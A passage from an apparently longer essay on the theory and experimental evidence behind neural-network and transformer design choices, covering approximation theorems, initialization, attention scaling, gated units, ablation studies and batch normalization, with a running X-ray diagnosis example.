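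On a small regression problem and a fluid-flow problem, the resulting networks generalized better than networks grown by two earlier methods or by inserting layers at random. The method gives a reason for the position of each new layer, but only after some training, and it stops adding layers when the score on held-out data stops improving.

### The universal approximation theorem

People sometimes cite the universal approximation theorem as the mathematical reason that neural networks work. It concerns networks with one hidden layer, meaning one layer of units between input and output. Take any continuous function $g$ on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and any tolerance $\varepsilon$ above zero. If the nonlinearity $\sigma$ is continuous and is not a polynomial, there is some number of units $m$, and some choice of weights, for which

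$$\left|\, g(x) - \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\, \sigma(w_j \cdot x + b_j) \right| \le \varepsilon$$

at every input $x$ in the set.

With a single input, the proof in *From Approximation to Emergence* builds a staircase that follows the curve of $g$. It cuts the interval from 0 to 1 into short pieces and assigns one unit to each cut. Each unit outputs 0 to the left of its cut and 1 to the right, and its outgoing weight is the change in $g$ over that piece. If the slope of $g$ never exceeds 5 and the tolerance is 0.1, fifty steps are enough.

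With more inputs, the staircase needs a value for every cell of a grid. Under the same conditions, the small X-ray network's three brightness measurements would require $50^3$, or 125,000, cells, and ten measurements would require about 98 quadrillion. The monograph describes this construction as essentially a lookup table, and no one could gather enough films to fill it in.

The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist for a large enough network. It does not give a practical size or guarantee that training will find the weights, or that a network fitted to some films will read others correctly. It also helps little in choosing between designs, because nearly all the candidates meet its condition. ReLU and the older S-shaped nonlinearities are non-polynomial, so both qualify. The theorem does rule out polynomial nonlinearities. For example, a network with one hidden layer whose units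 square their sums can compute only quadratic functions, however wide it is.

More refined theorems show that smaller networks are enough for smoother functions. If a function of $d$ inputs has $k$ bounded derivatives, a network with on the order of $\varepsilon^{-d/k}$ units can approximate it to within a tolerance $\varepsilon$. With ten inputs and a tolerance of 0.1, that is about ten billion units for $k=1$ but only about a hundred for $k=5$, ignoring constant factors. Barron's 1993 theorem shows that for functions with little rapid oscillation, the average squared error can fall in proportion to $1/m$ as the number of units $m$ grows, without the need for a grid. Designers can't apply either result because they don't know how smooth the function from films to diagnoses is.

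Ye sees a significant gap between this theory and how people design networks. Practical networks are often far smaller than the theorems require, and researchers rarely examine mathematically how well the transformer can approximate functions. He doubts that the gap has done much harm to theory or practice. He also thinks it may be more realistic to accept that different tasks need different, carefully crafted architectures, just as animals have nervous systems adapted to flying, running or seeing.

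### Starting weights

The scale of the random starting weights is one choice that a designer can derive. Consider a layer with $n$ inputs and $n$ units, each followed by a ReLU. The computer draws every weight independently, with mean zero and variance $v$, and sets the constants to zero. Each unit computes the sum $z = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n$. Because the weights are independent and average zero, the cross terms in $z^2$ cancel on average, and the mean of $z^2$ is $nvq$, where $q$ is the mean square of the inputs. The sum is as likely to be negative as positive, and the ReLU erases the negative half. The mean square of the layer's output is therefore

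$$q_{\text{next}} = \frac{nv}{2}\, q.$$

An older rule, named after Yann LeCun, sets $v = 1/n$. This keeps the mean square of each layer's sums equal to that of its inputs, but the ReLU then halves it. Over 30 layers the mean square shrinks by a factor of $2^{30}$, slightly more than a billion, and a typical signal becomes about 33,000 times smaller. Setting $v = 2/n$ makes the multiplier exactly 1, so the signal keeps its size at any depth. With $v = 4/n$, the mean square would grow by a factor of $2^{30}$. The same multiplier applies to the corrections that training passes back from the output to the early layers, so under the older rule those layers would hardly learn.

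This is the kind of design rationale Rahimi and Recht wanted, a simple theorem that a newcomer can learn in an afternoon. It also passes the test proposed for step 1, because a designer can predict before running anything which of the two settings will cause trouble at 30 layers.

The derivation has to change when the rest of the architecture does. If residual connections add each layer's input to its output, and the two are uncorrelated and equally large, the mean square doubles at each addition, and 30 layers again multiply it by a billion. Designers can prevent this by scaling down each layer's output before adding it. Dividing the output by the square root of the depth limits the total growth to a factor of about 2.7, and dividing it by the depth removes nearly all of it. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* reports that, as depth increases, the two rules lead realistic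 transformers to qualitatively different solutions, and that it is not yet clear which case is more important to study. The mathematics has narrowed a wide range of options to two, but it does not establish which one to use.

The calculation is also limited to networks before training, because it assumes independent weights, and training makes the weights depend on one another and on the data. It can help a team avoid a failed training run, but a hospital cannot use it to predict how many cases of pneumonia the trained network will miss.

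### Attention scores

Transformer designers can justify another scaling factor in a similar way. An attention layer computes a score for how relevant one token is to another. It does this by taking a list of numbers computed from each token, multiplying the two lists entry by entry, and adding up the products. Suppose each list has 64 entries, and all the entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Each product then also has variance 1, so the sum has variance 64 and a standard deviation of 8. Dividing every score by 8 brings the standard deviation back to 1.

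The division matters because of the next step. The layer turns scores into proportions with a function called the softmax, which raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total. Suppose one token scores 8 and another scores 0. Without the division, the first gets a share of

$$\frac{e^8}{e^8+e^0} \approx 0.9997,$$

so the layer practically ignores the second. After the division the scores are 1 and 0, and the shares are 0.73 and 0.27. The unscaled version is also harder to correct. If the layer has picked the wrong token, training has to change the scores, but near 0.9997 a small change in the original score barely moves the share. It moves the share about 73 times as much in the scaled version, even after the division by 8.

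This argument, too, describes the start of training, and trained lists may not be independent. If training made two lists identical, their products would all be positive and would add up to about 64, so dividing by 8 would give a score of 8 again. A designer who cared most about the trained network could therefore argue for dividing by 64. Both arguments are sound given their assumptions, and we need measurements to decide which assumption fits a trained network.

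### Learning rates that carry over to wider networks

A large network may be too expensive to train more than once, so its designers want to find a good learning rate on a small one. Under the usual settings, the best learning rate changes with width. Maximal update parametrization gives rules for scaling the starting weights and learning rates so that the best setting stays nearly the same across widths.

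The reasoning is easiest to follow for a hidden layer trained with Adam, the variant of gradient descent in Rahimi's rounding example. Adam adjusts its steps so that each weight moves by roughly the learning rate, whether its gradient is large or small. The $n$ small changes to a unit's weights tend to push its sum in the same direction, so for inputs of about size 1, one step shifts the sum by about $n$ times the learning rate. Suppose a team tries several rates at width 256 and finds that 0.004 works best. One step shifts each sum by about 1. At width 4,096, the same rate would shift it by about 16, which could wreck training. Dividing the rate by 16, to 0.00025, brings the shift back to 1. The small network's hidden layer has 1/256 as many weights, so searching for the best rate there takes far less computation.

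The full method also covers the output layer, where scaling affects how the network learns. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, researchers have worked out every way of scaling with width that keeps training from stalling or diverging, and each leads to one of two behaviours as networks grow. In the first, often called lazy, the weights and the hidden units' responses barely change during training, but the many tiny changes add up to a different output. In the second, called rich, which maximal update parametrization produces, the hidden units adapt to the data.

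The paper reproduces a small experiment that shows the contrast. Researchers trained a network with 200 hidden units to imitate one with three. When they multiplied its output by 0.1, the weights grew and gathered around the three directions the smaller network used. When they multiplied it by 30, the error still fell but the weights hardly moved, so a seemingly minor choice of scale determined whether the hidden units learned anything.

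Yang and colleagues trained transformers of several widths on Wikipedia text. Under the usual settings, the best learning rate fell as width increased. Under maximal update parametrization, the best base rate, meaning the rate before the correction for width, stayed nearly constant. A related rule covers batch size, the number of examples averaged over before each step. With plain gradient descent, training follows nearly the same course if the batch size and learning rate are both doubled and the number of steps is halved. For methods like Adam, the theoretical rule is to multiply the learning rate by the square root of two when the batch size doubles.

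These rules are about as close as deep learning comes to ordinary engineering calculation, but the proof behind them concerns infinitely wide networks and does not fully explain why the method works at practical widths. Researchers have found evidence that a few statistics of the network stabilize quickly as it widens, which may account for much of the method's success. The team still has to find the 0.004 by experiment. The rules only transfer a setting from a narrow network to a wider one of the same design, so they give no reason to prefer that design.

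### Gated linear units

One small change to the transformer shows what can happen when no derivation is available. Where a hidden unit in the standard feed-forward layer computes one weighted sum, a gated linear unit computes two, applies the nonlinearity to one of them, and multiplies the results:

$$\text{ordinary: } \phi(w \cdot x) \qquad\qquad \text{gated: } \phi(w \cdot x)\,(p \cdot x).$$

If the first sum is 0.7 and $\phi$ is the ReLU, an ordinary unit outputs 0.7. A gated unit multiplies that value by the second sum, so second sums of 0.5, 0 and −2 give outputs of 0.35, 0 and −1.4.

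Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested five gated versions of a layer against three ordinary ones in a transformer that fills in missing stretches of text. Gating requires a third weight matrix, so he narrowed the gated layers from 3,072 hidden units to 2,048 to keep both kinds at about 4.7 million weights per layer. He measured the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct text, so lower is better. The table lists six of the eight versions. GELU and Swish are smooth functions similar to ReLU, and the bilinear version multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs without applying a nonlinearity to either.

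| Feed-forward layer | Gated? | After 65,536 steps | After 524,288 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | no | 1.997 | 1.677 |
| GELU | no | 1.983 | 1.679 |
| Bilinear | yes | 1.960 | 1.648 |
| ReLU, gated | yes | 1.953 | 1.645 |
| Swish, gated (SwiGLU) | yes | 1.944 | 1.636 |
| GELU, gated (GEGLU) | yes | 1.942 | 1.633 |

After the full training, every gated version beat every ordinary one. The best scored 0.044 lower than the ReLU version, giving each correct token about 4.5% more probability on average. The difference is small but probably not luck, since repeated shorter runs of one design typically varied by 0.01 or less. The bilinear version's success suggests that most of the gain came from the multiplication, and less from the exact shape of the nonlinearity. Shazeer then trained each model once more on a set of language-understanding tests. He called the results noisy, but the gated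 versions did best on most of the tests.

He wrote, "We attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence." The joke is a frank version of step 1, since the designer of a successful component admits that he doesn't know why it works. His evidence was still good, because he kept the number of weights and the amount of computation equal, used held-out text and measured how much the runs varied.

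Other developers adopted the component without waiting for a theory. By 2026 the Swish version had become the default feed-forward layer in modern language models, according to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which cites Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Other teams can test by experiment whether the advantage holds up, but Lyu and colleagues wanted to know where it came from.

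Their explanation uses the neural tangent kernel, a table with one row and one column for each training example. The entry for two examples is

$$K_{ij} = \nabla f(x_i) \cdot \nabla f(x_j),$$

where $\nabla f(x)$ lists how much the network's output on $x$ would change if each weight moved slightly. The entry measures how far a training step on one example also shifts the output on the other. In the kernel regime, which is the lazy behaviour of extremely wide networks, this table stays fixed during training, and the course of training follows from it.

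Suppose there are only two films. A step on either film shifts its own output by 1 unit and the other film's by 0.8. If the network's outputs are too high on both films, the two corrections reinforce each other and the error shrinks at a rate of 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. If one output is too high and the other too low, the corrections partly cancel and the rate is only 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. These rates are the eigenvalues of the table. Its condition number is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest, here 9. A high condition number means training removes some errors quickly and others very slowly.

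Lyu and colleagues show that gating approximately multiplies each entry by the similarity of the two inputs. If the films have a similarity of 0.5, the shared effect falls from 0.8 to 0.4. The rates become 1.4 and 0.6, and the condition number drops to about 2.3. With the gate, correcting the network's error on one film interferes less with the other.

The theorem extends this to $n$ training examples with $d$ inputs each. For a two-layer ReLU network, it gives a condition number of order $n/d$ without the gate and $n/d^2$ with it. These exact orders need some caution, because a condition number cannot be smaller than 1, yet $n/d^2$ is 0.1 with 1,000 examples and 100 inputs. The coefficients in the paper's proof sketch seem to give $n$ and $n/d$ instead. In both versions, gating lowers the condition number by a factor of order $d$.

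A lower condition number gives a better guarantee on training time. If the condition number is $k$, the training error after $t$ steps is at most

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)^{t}$$

times its starting value. With $k=100$, the bound guarantees a hundredfold reduction after 459 steps. With $k=10$, it takes 44. This is a worst-case guarantee, so actual training may be faster in both cases.

The theory also predicts that the ordinary network will have the lower error at first. In the example with two films, suppose the learning rate is 0.5 and the starting error consists of 3 units shared by both films and 1 unit in opposite directions. The total squared error is 10. After one step it is 0.90 for the ordinary network and 1.30 for the gated one, because the ordinary network removes the shared error faster. After two steps the figures are 0.66 and 0.31, because the ordinary network removes the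 opposed error slowly. Lyu and colleagues observed this reversal in two-layer networks, on artificial data and on images of handwritten digits. They also found that gating lowered the condition number in a small vision transformer and in GPT-2, an early language model, although their theorem does not cover either.

The explanation is still incomplete. The proof covers only two-layer networks in the kernel regime, with inputs drawn from a bell curve. X-ray films and sentences don't follow that distribution, and hidden units in the kernel regime don't adapt to the data, although most researchers consider such adaptation essential to deep learning. The proof is also for the gated ReLU, while most language models use the gated Swish.

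Lyu and colleagues also tested whether gating helps a network generalize. They compared the generalization gap, the difference between the error on new data and the error on training data, in two image models and GPT-2. At the same training error, gated and ordinary networks had nearly the same gap, with no statistically significant difference. Changing the optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights, affected the gap much more. They conclude that gated networks do better mainly because their training error falls faster. Shazeer's figures are compatible with this, since the best gated version's advantage shrank from 0.055 after the shorter training to 0.044 after the longer, but two measurements are too few to confirm it.

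Between 2020 and 2026, a widely used component had strong test results but no accepted explanation. Lyu and colleagues have now proposed one, which concerns the speed of training. A hospital using a gated network could not have learned from this explanation which patients the network would misread, and would have no reason to revise its estimate of the error rate. In this case, the missing explanation was more a gap in the science of training than a hidden danger to users. The lack of an explanation for another component might hide such a danger, if that component worked only on a particular kind of data.

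### The prospects for a general theory

Isolated derivations like these might eventually lead to a theory that designers could use to derive whole architectures. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, published in April 2026 by fourteen researchers, gives five lines of evidence that such a theory is emerging and proposes to call it "learning mechanics".

- Researchers can solve some simplified networks exactly. In networks without nonlinearities, for example, they can calculate the order in which training picks up patterns, with the strongest first.
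- Very large networks become simpler to describe as their width or depth approaches infinity, which is how researchers discovered the lazy and rich behaviours.
- Some overall measurements follow simple laws. The error on new data falls as a power of the network's size, the amount of data and the amount of computation.
- Researchers can separate the effects of some hyperparameters, as they did for width and learning rate.
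- Different architectures trained on different data often behave alike, which suggests a common cause.

A company can use the power laws for planning, by extrapolating from the errors of small networks to the error of a large one. But nobody knows why the error follows a power law, and no theory can reliably predict how steep the curve will be for a new architecture and data set. Researchers know more about a regularity called the edge of stability. When they train a network on all its data at once with learning rate $\eta$, the curvature of the error surface in its steepest direction rises to about $2/\eta$ and stays there, so at a learning rate of 0.02 it would level off near 100. Theorists can explain why it stops at that value, but have no quantitative account of why it rises in realistic networks.

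The paper also expects the theory to predict averages and totals, such as the error over many examples, much as the physics of gases predicts pressure without following each molecule. It considers accurate average-case predictions a better goal than strict worst-case guarantees. It expects the theory to be too low-level to answer questions about meaning without the study of trained networks' internal mechanisms. Even a mature theory might therefore show an X-ray team how wide to make its network and how much data to collect, but not whether the network based its predictions on the lungs.

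The paper describes current practice much as Rahimi did in the 2017 speech it cites. It acknowledges that trial and error still prevails and calls the training and use of large models "more alchemy than science".

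## Experiments that test architectural choices

Developers can settle so few architectural choices with mathematics that they make most of the others by experiment. The usual method is ablation, which means removing or replacing one part of a system and measuring the effect. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) gives an unusually full account of this work. It describes how the company, which hosts and trains openly available models, built SmolLM3, a language model with 3 billion weights.

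### How one team chose its architecture

The team began with the architecture of Llama, Meta's family of open models, because other engineers had already found and fixed many of its problems. They tested most changes on a smaller model with about 1 billion weights, which took a day and a half to train on eight graphics processors. They tried one change at a time. If a change raised the scores, or saved memory or time without lowering them much, they added it to the model and tested the next change against the new version.

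The playbook says careful reasoning cannot replace these tests, because plausible ideas about language models often turn out to be wrong. For example, training on a large archive of scientific papers can make a small model worse, even though the archive looks like excellent training material. The playbook suggests that the papers are too specialized and narrow in style.

One decision concerned two large tables. A language model uses the first to turn each token into a vector, and the second to turn its final vector into a score for every token that might come next. In the test model, each table had $128{,}256 \times 2{,}048$ entries, or about 263 million weights. Using one table for both jobs would make the model 18% smaller, which mattered because the team wanted SmolLM3 to run on phones. They trained three versions:

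| Tables | Layers | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| One, shared | 16 | 1.2 billion |
| Two, separate | 16 | 1.46 billion |
| Two, separate | 12 | 1.2 billion |

The first two versions differ only in the second table, and they performed about equally well on every test but one, so the extra table added almost nothing. The team kept the shared table. The last two versions differ only in depth, and the one with 16 layers did better than the one with 12.

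Another decision was also made for a practical reason, to save memory. An attention layer has several "heads" that search the earlier text in parallel, and each normally stores its own record of every earlier token. For a Llama model with 70 billion weights, these records would take up 20 gigabytes after 8,192 tokens. Heads can share records to reduce this. In the test model, which had 32 heads, sharing among groups of two, four or eight made little difference to the scores, but sharing among sixteen or all 32 lowered them. According to Hugging Face's *SmolLM3*, a test on a model with 3 billion weights also found that shared records could perform as well as separate ones.

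In both cases the designers knew why they wanted the change, and the experiment only had to show that it did little harm. Step 1 of the four-step argument, that designers cannot say why their architecture works, is therefore too broad. The designers could not have derived that groups of eight would be fine and groups of sixteen would not, but they could explain why they were looking for the largest harmless group.

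The team ran more than a hundred ablations, using about 115,000 processor-hours, compared with about 276,000 for the main training run. According to Hugging Face, developers can safely rule out a change for a large model if it hurts a small one, but if it helps, they need to test it for longer on a model closer to the final one. Two large comparisons of transformer designs provide evidence about how far such results carry over.

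### Forty changes under one recipe

Researchers who propose a change to the transformer normally publish experiments in which it helps, but developers have adopted few of these changes. To find out why, in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Fedus, Narang and colleagues (2021) rebuilt more than forty variants in the same software and compared them with a standard transformer of 223 million weights. They kept the training settings the same almost throughout, and tried to match either the number of weights or the amount of computation. They trained each model to fill in missing stretches of text, then on three other tasks, including summarizing news articles. They also trained each design from scratch to translate English into German.

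Most of the changes brought no meaningful improvement. The ones that helped tended to fall into three groups:

- small changes, such as gated linear units or a simpler kind of normalization;
- changes that added weights or made the model slower;
- changes that researchers had originally developed in the software used for the comparison.

The gains from extra weights or computation are not very surprising. One such design, the Switch Transformer, had 1.1 billion weights, although it used only some of them for each token. The success of designs from the same software is more troubling, because it suggests that some published gains depend on details of the code that the papers do not mention. Fedus and colleagues thought this was plausible. To check whether they had built the other variants incorrectly, they wrote to the inventors of twelve. Six replied, and all six confirmed that the code was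 right.

The gated units did well again. The Swish version reached a final error of 1.789, compared with 1.838 for the standard transformer. But Shazeer, who had reported the original result in 2020, also co-wrote this study, and the training set-up closely resembled his earlier one. The result is therefore weaker confirmation than the same result from another team using different software would have been.

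The team used the Universal Transformer, which applies the same block repeatedly, to test whether a design might have done badly because it needed different training settings. With the shared settings, its error after the shorter training was 2.40, well above the standard transformer's 2.182. The team then tried 25 other configurations. Only two improved on the first result, and the best reached 2.265.

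Fedus and colleagues argued that a truly useful change should work without special tuning, and that if the settings were the problem, a few more of the designs should have happened to work well with them. This is reasonable for a developer who wants to add a part to an existing model. It is less fair to the inventors, because engineers had developed the shared settings for ordinary transformers. The comparison shows that most of the changes did not help under these settings, but some might have helped with settings of their own.

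### Nineteen changes at a larger scale

Five years later, Zhao, Lu and colleagues at Tencent (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, asked the same question about newer designs. They used models with 1.2 billion and 3 billion weights and tested 19 changes (the paper's total of 20 includes the unmodified baseline). The team trained every model with 1.2 billion weights on the same 23 billion tokens in the same order, with the same settings. They then averaged each of these models' accuracy across 12 tests of reading, general knowledge and common sense.

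They also measured how much luck affected the scores. Three baseline models that differed only in their random seeds scored 48.20%, 48.15% and 48.53%, with a mean of 48.29% and a standard deviation of 0.208 percentage points. This gives a scale for judging the other models. The best of them used Softpick, which changes how an attention layer divides its attention. The ordinary softmax gives every token some share. Softpick subtracts the average share from each and replaces negative results with zero, so with four tokens, shares of 0.70, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04 become 0.45, 0, 0 and 0. Its inventors wanted to eliminate attention sinks, uninformative tokens that attract a lot of attention. The Softpick model scored 49.22%, so its z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it beat the baseline, was

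$$z = \frac{0.4922 - 0.4829}{0.00208} = 4.47.$$

A z-score above 2 would be fairly convincing if the team had tested only one change. With 19 changes that make no difference, the probability that at least one will pass a 5% test by luck is $1 - 0.95^{19}$, or about 62%. The Bonferroni correction compensates by multiplying each test's p-value by the number of tests. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least that extreme by luck.

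Before the correction, six changes appeared to help, six appeared to hurt, and seven had no clear effect. After the correction, only two improvements, Softpick and HybridNorm, and five of the losses remained. The table shows selected results as differences in average accuracy, in percentage points, from the baseline of the same size.

| Change | What it alters | At 1.2 billion | z-score | At 3 billion |
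|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | attention shares | +0.9 | 4.47 | +0.9 |
| HybridNorm | position of normalization | +0.7 | 3.19 | training failed |
| QK-Norm | size of the vectors that attention compares | +0.5 | 2.51 | +1.4 |
| ReLU² | feed-forward nonlinearity | +0.5 | 2.36 | +0.9 |
| QK-Norm with GEGLU | both of these parts | +0.3 | 1.60 | +1.7 |
| AttnRes | residual connections | −6.1 | −29.47 | −6.7 |
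| SSMax | scale of attention scores | −6.2 | −29.94 | training failed |
| Sigmoid attention | attention shares | −16.1 | −77.68 | −18.0 |

Even the two surviving improvements are less certain than their z-scores indicate, because three runs give only a rough estimate of the noise. HybridNorm had a single run at this size. Using a t-distribution instead of a normal curve, to account for the uncertainty in the standard deviation, raises its p-value from 0.0014 to about 0.11, before any correction for multiple tests.

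The evidence for Softpick is better, because Zhao and colleagues trained it three times and all three models beat all three baselines. A test that accounts for variation in both groups gives a p-value of 0.0053. They say this test does not become less reliable as the number of designs grows, but they chose Softpick for repeated runs because it was the strongest design of its type. Correcting for the number of designs therefore still seems appropriate, and it raises the p-value to about 0.10. The three largest losses remain significant under the stricter calculation. The paper is inconsistent about whether the three seeds changed the order of the training data. If they did not, the true noise could be larger.

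### From 1.2 to 3 billion weights

Zhao and colleagues next tested 12 of the changes, along with a baseline, in models with 3 billion weights. Training failed for three of the changes, including HybridNorm, one of the two apparent successes. They repeated the HybridNorm run with two more seeds, and it failed each time, between steps 2,800 and 3,500 of a planned 44,000. They attribute this to a known weakness in designs that normalize a layer's output after adding it to the input, as HybridNorm does in its feed-forward layers. The signals can grow with depth, and the larger model had 28 layers instead of 24.

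The learning rate may also have contributed. The team kept it at 0.0003 while increasing the width from 2,048 to 3,072. Under the rule for hidden layers trained with Adam, which scales the learning rate inversely with width, the wider model's rate would have been 0.0002. The baseline trained successfully at the higher rate, and HybridNorm might have done so at a lower one. The team acknowledges that the failed designs could work with different settings.

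Seven changes that had scored above the baseline at 1.2 billion weights did so again at 3 billion. These results are encouraging but not independent, because the team compared all seven changes with a single baseline run at the larger size. If that run happened to score low, all seven changes would look better than they are. The ranking also changed, with Softpick falling from first to sixth and the combination of QK-Norm and GEGLU rising from the lower half to first. A small experiment may therefore show whether a change helps but not which change helps most.

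Some of the losses raise doubts about Hugging Face's rule that a change can be rejected for a large model if it hurts a small one. Two changes that lowered the scores in this comparison, AttnRes and HyperConnections, improved much larger models of a different type, according to their inventors. Zhao's team could test only a simplified version of HyperConnections, so its poor result may be weak evidence about the original. If the inventors' results hold up, though, the rule has exceptions.

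Two careful teams reasonably made opposite choices about QK-Norm. It helped at both model sizes in Zhao's experiments, although the gain at the smaller size was not statistically significant after correction. Hugging Face left it out of SmolLM3 because another group had found that it makes models worse at retrieving information from long texts. Zhao's models processed at most 1,024 tokens at a time, while Hugging Face wanted a model that could handle about 128,000.

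The results also complicate the account of gated units. In Shazeer's experiments, every gated layer beat every ordinary one, but he did not try ReLU², an ordinary layer that squares the ReLU's output. With equal numbers of weights, ReLU² scored slightly above the gated baseline at both sizes in Zhao's comparison. The advantage at the smaller size was not statistically significant after the correction, so it may be due to chance. Still, the results suggest that an ordinary layer can do about as well as a gated one if it has the right nonlinearity.

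Almost all of the 19 changes came from papers that claimed an improvement over a standard design, and many gave a reason for it. Most of those improvements did not appear in this setting. Grouping the designs by mechanism did not help predict the results either. Softpick and sigmoid attention both drop the rule that attention shares add up to one, yet one finished first and the other last. This partly supports step 1, since it suggests that published reasons for a design are often poor guides to how it will perform in another team's model. The results are not a fair estimate of how often those reasons fail, because Zhao's team selected the designs to cover several categories and did not tune the settings for any of them.

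### A large failure with a small change in loss

Of these cases, sigmoid attention is the most relevant to whether people can trust a test score. Its loss, the error at predicting held-out text, was 2.547, only 2.4% above the baseline's 2.489, but its average accuracy on the 12 tests fell by 16 points. A team that chose architectures by loss might have judged it only slightly worse and adopted it for another advantage, such as speed.

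The largest drop was on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The answer often depends on something much earlier, such as a character's name. The baseline got 42% right, and the sigmoid model got almost none.

Zhao and colleagues think that sigmoid attention cannot focus sharply enough on one token. Suppose a passage has 1,024 tokens, and the name scores 8 while the other 1,023 tokens score 0. The softmax makes tokens compete for a fixed total, and gives the name a share of

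$$\frac{e^8}{e^8 + 1023 \times e^0} \approx 0.74.$$

Sigmoid attention converts each token's score separately into a number between 0 and 1, using the same function that gave the X-ray network its probability, and then divides by the number of tokens. A score of 8 becomes almost 1 and a score of 0 becomes 0.5. Before the division, the name therefore contributes almost 1 and the other tokens together contribute about 511, so the name makes up only 0.2% of the total. The layer can learn a constant that lowers all the scores, which would reduce the influence of the irrelevant tokens. The constant started at zero in these experiments. A lower starting value might have worked better, but the shared recipe did not allow a search for one.

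The loss changed so little because it is an average over all tokens, and a model can predict most of them from grammar and nearby words. Suppose only one token in a hundred requires the model to look up a name. If its probability for the correct token in those cases fell from 50% to 0.15%, the average loss would rise by

$$0.01 \times \ln\frac{0.50}{0.0015} \approx 0.058,$$

which is the entire difference between the two models. These proportions are invented, but they show that a model can lose an ability almost completely without much effect on its average.

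This explanation is probably incomplete. According to the paper, accuracy on the other 11 tests fell by 3 to 8 points each. Together with the collapse on LAMBADA, those drops would lower the average by only about 6 to 11 points, not 16. The paper also reports that one of the other poor designs, which subtracts one softmax from another, does not fit the pattern neatly. Loss did work as a warning sign for AttnRes, where it rose by 13%.

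The X-ray network had a low overall miss rate but a high one on portable films. Sigmoid attention had the same problem, with an average that hid a large failure in a small part of the data. Zhao's team found the failure in sigmoid attention because one of the 12 tests happened to depend on the missing ability, and they worked out a mechanism afterwards. This is some evidence against step 2 of the four-step argument, that nobody can predict where a network will fail without knowing why its architecture works. Testing each ability separately was enough to locate the failure, but the team had to choose the right test, and understanding how attention works would have been a good reason to include it.

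### Batch normalization

Designers can have a reason for a successful component and still be wrong about why it works, as the history of batch normalization shows. During training, this technique takes each unit's sums over a batch of examples, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. If a unit's sums for four films are 2, 4, 6 and 8, they become about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The network then multiplies the results by a learned scale and adds a learned constant.

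Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalization in 2015. Each layer of a neural network learns from the outputs of the layers before it, and those outputs keep changing because the earlier layers are also learning. Each layer therefore has to keep adjusting to new inputs. Ioffe and Szegedy called this internal covariate shift, and argued that holding the mean and spread of the inputs steady would make training faster. Training did become faster, and their explanation became widely accepted.

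Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested the accepted explanation of batch normalization in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), published the year after Rahimi's complaint about the technique. They trained a network to classify small photographs, and it reached 83% accuracy on new images with batch normalization and 80% without. They then trained a third version, adding random noise immediately after each normalization. They changed the noise's mean and spread at every step, deliberately restoring the instability that batch normalization was supposed to remove.

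If batch normalization sped up training by making layer inputs more stable, the noise should have cancelled most of the benefit. But the noisy network trained almost as well as the one with ordinary batch normalization, and much better than the one without it, even though its layer inputs were less stable than those of the unnormalized network.

Each normalization may remove some of the noise added at the previous one, which would keep the instability from building up. When the team added the same noise to the network without batch normalization, the network failed to train at all, so unstable inputs can be harmful. The experiment shows only that batch normalization can help without keeping each layer's inputs steady.

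Santurkar and colleagues also tested a broader version of the original idea by measuring how much the best adjustment to each layer changed once the earlier layers had been updated. Batch normalization did not reduce this change, and often increased it. The contrast was sharpest in a 25-layer network without nonlinearities, where the best adjustments changed a great deal with batch normalization and hardly at all without it, yet the normalized network trained far better.

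"How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?" proposes that batch normalization makes the error surface smoother, so the slope at one point better predicts the slope nearby. For a single weight $w$ with error $\frac{c}{2}w^2$, where $c$ is the curvature, each training step multiplies the weight by $1 - \eta c$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If $\eta c$ is greater than 2, the weight overshoots the minimum by more each time. The learning rate must therefore stay below 0.02 when the curvature is 100, but it can be almost 0.2 when the curvature is 10. A smoother surface thus allows larger steps and faster training.

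The team measured how much the slope changed as they moved along its direction. Early in training, it changed nearly a hundred times less with batch normalization. They also proved a result about adding the technique to one layer. Let $g$ list how the error would change with a unit's output on each of the $m$ examples in a batch, let $\hat{y}$ be the normalized outputs, $\sigma$ their standard deviation before normalization, and $\gamma$ the learned scale. The corresponding list $\hat{g}$ for the network with batch normalization satisfies

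$$\|\hat{g}\|^2 \le \frac{\gamma^2}{\sigma^2}\left(\|g\|^2 - \frac{1}{m}\Big(\sum_i g_i\Big)^2 - \frac{1}{m}\,(g\cdot\hat{y})^2\right).$$

The two subtracted terms correspond to changes that batch normalization cancels, which are shifting all the outputs in the batch equally and stretching them around their mean. These changes no longer affect the error. For the four films, suppose $g$ is (3, 1, 1, 3), which has a squared length of 20. The first subtracted term is $8^2/4 = 16$ and the second is 0, so if $\gamma$ equals $\sigma$, the bound falls to 4. The bound can also rise if the learned scale is much larger than the original spread, so the theorem does not guarantee a smoother surface.

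Other kinds of normalization worked about as well as batch normalization, even though they did less to stabilize the inputs. The team concluded that batch normalization's benefits might be "somewhat serendipitous". They tested the smoothness account mainly on the photograph classifier and the network without nonlinearities. They left out networks with residual connections because those connections seem to provide some of the same benefits. Transformers usually normalize each token's vector separately, without using the rest of the batch, so the smoothness account may not apply to them in the same form.

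Later research makes it harder to treat smoothness as a fixed property that a designer can build in. When a network trains on all the data at once and reaches the edge of stability, the steepest curvature settles near $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The curvature along a network's training path therefore depends partly on the learning rate. This does not contradict the measurements by Santurkar's team, who trained their classifier on small batches. A network with batch normalization can train at a higher rate than one without it, and may stay in flatter regions partly for that reason. The smoothness account explains why the higher rate is possible, but perhaps not all of the difference between the surfaces that the two networks cross during training.

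Engineers used batch normalization successfully for three years with an explanation, internal covariate shift, that was probably wrong. A hospital that trusted a network because its designers could cite that explanation would have had a poor reason for its trust. If the hospital had tested the network thoroughly, the results would still have been equally good evidence after researchers rejected the explanation.

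### What an ablation establishes

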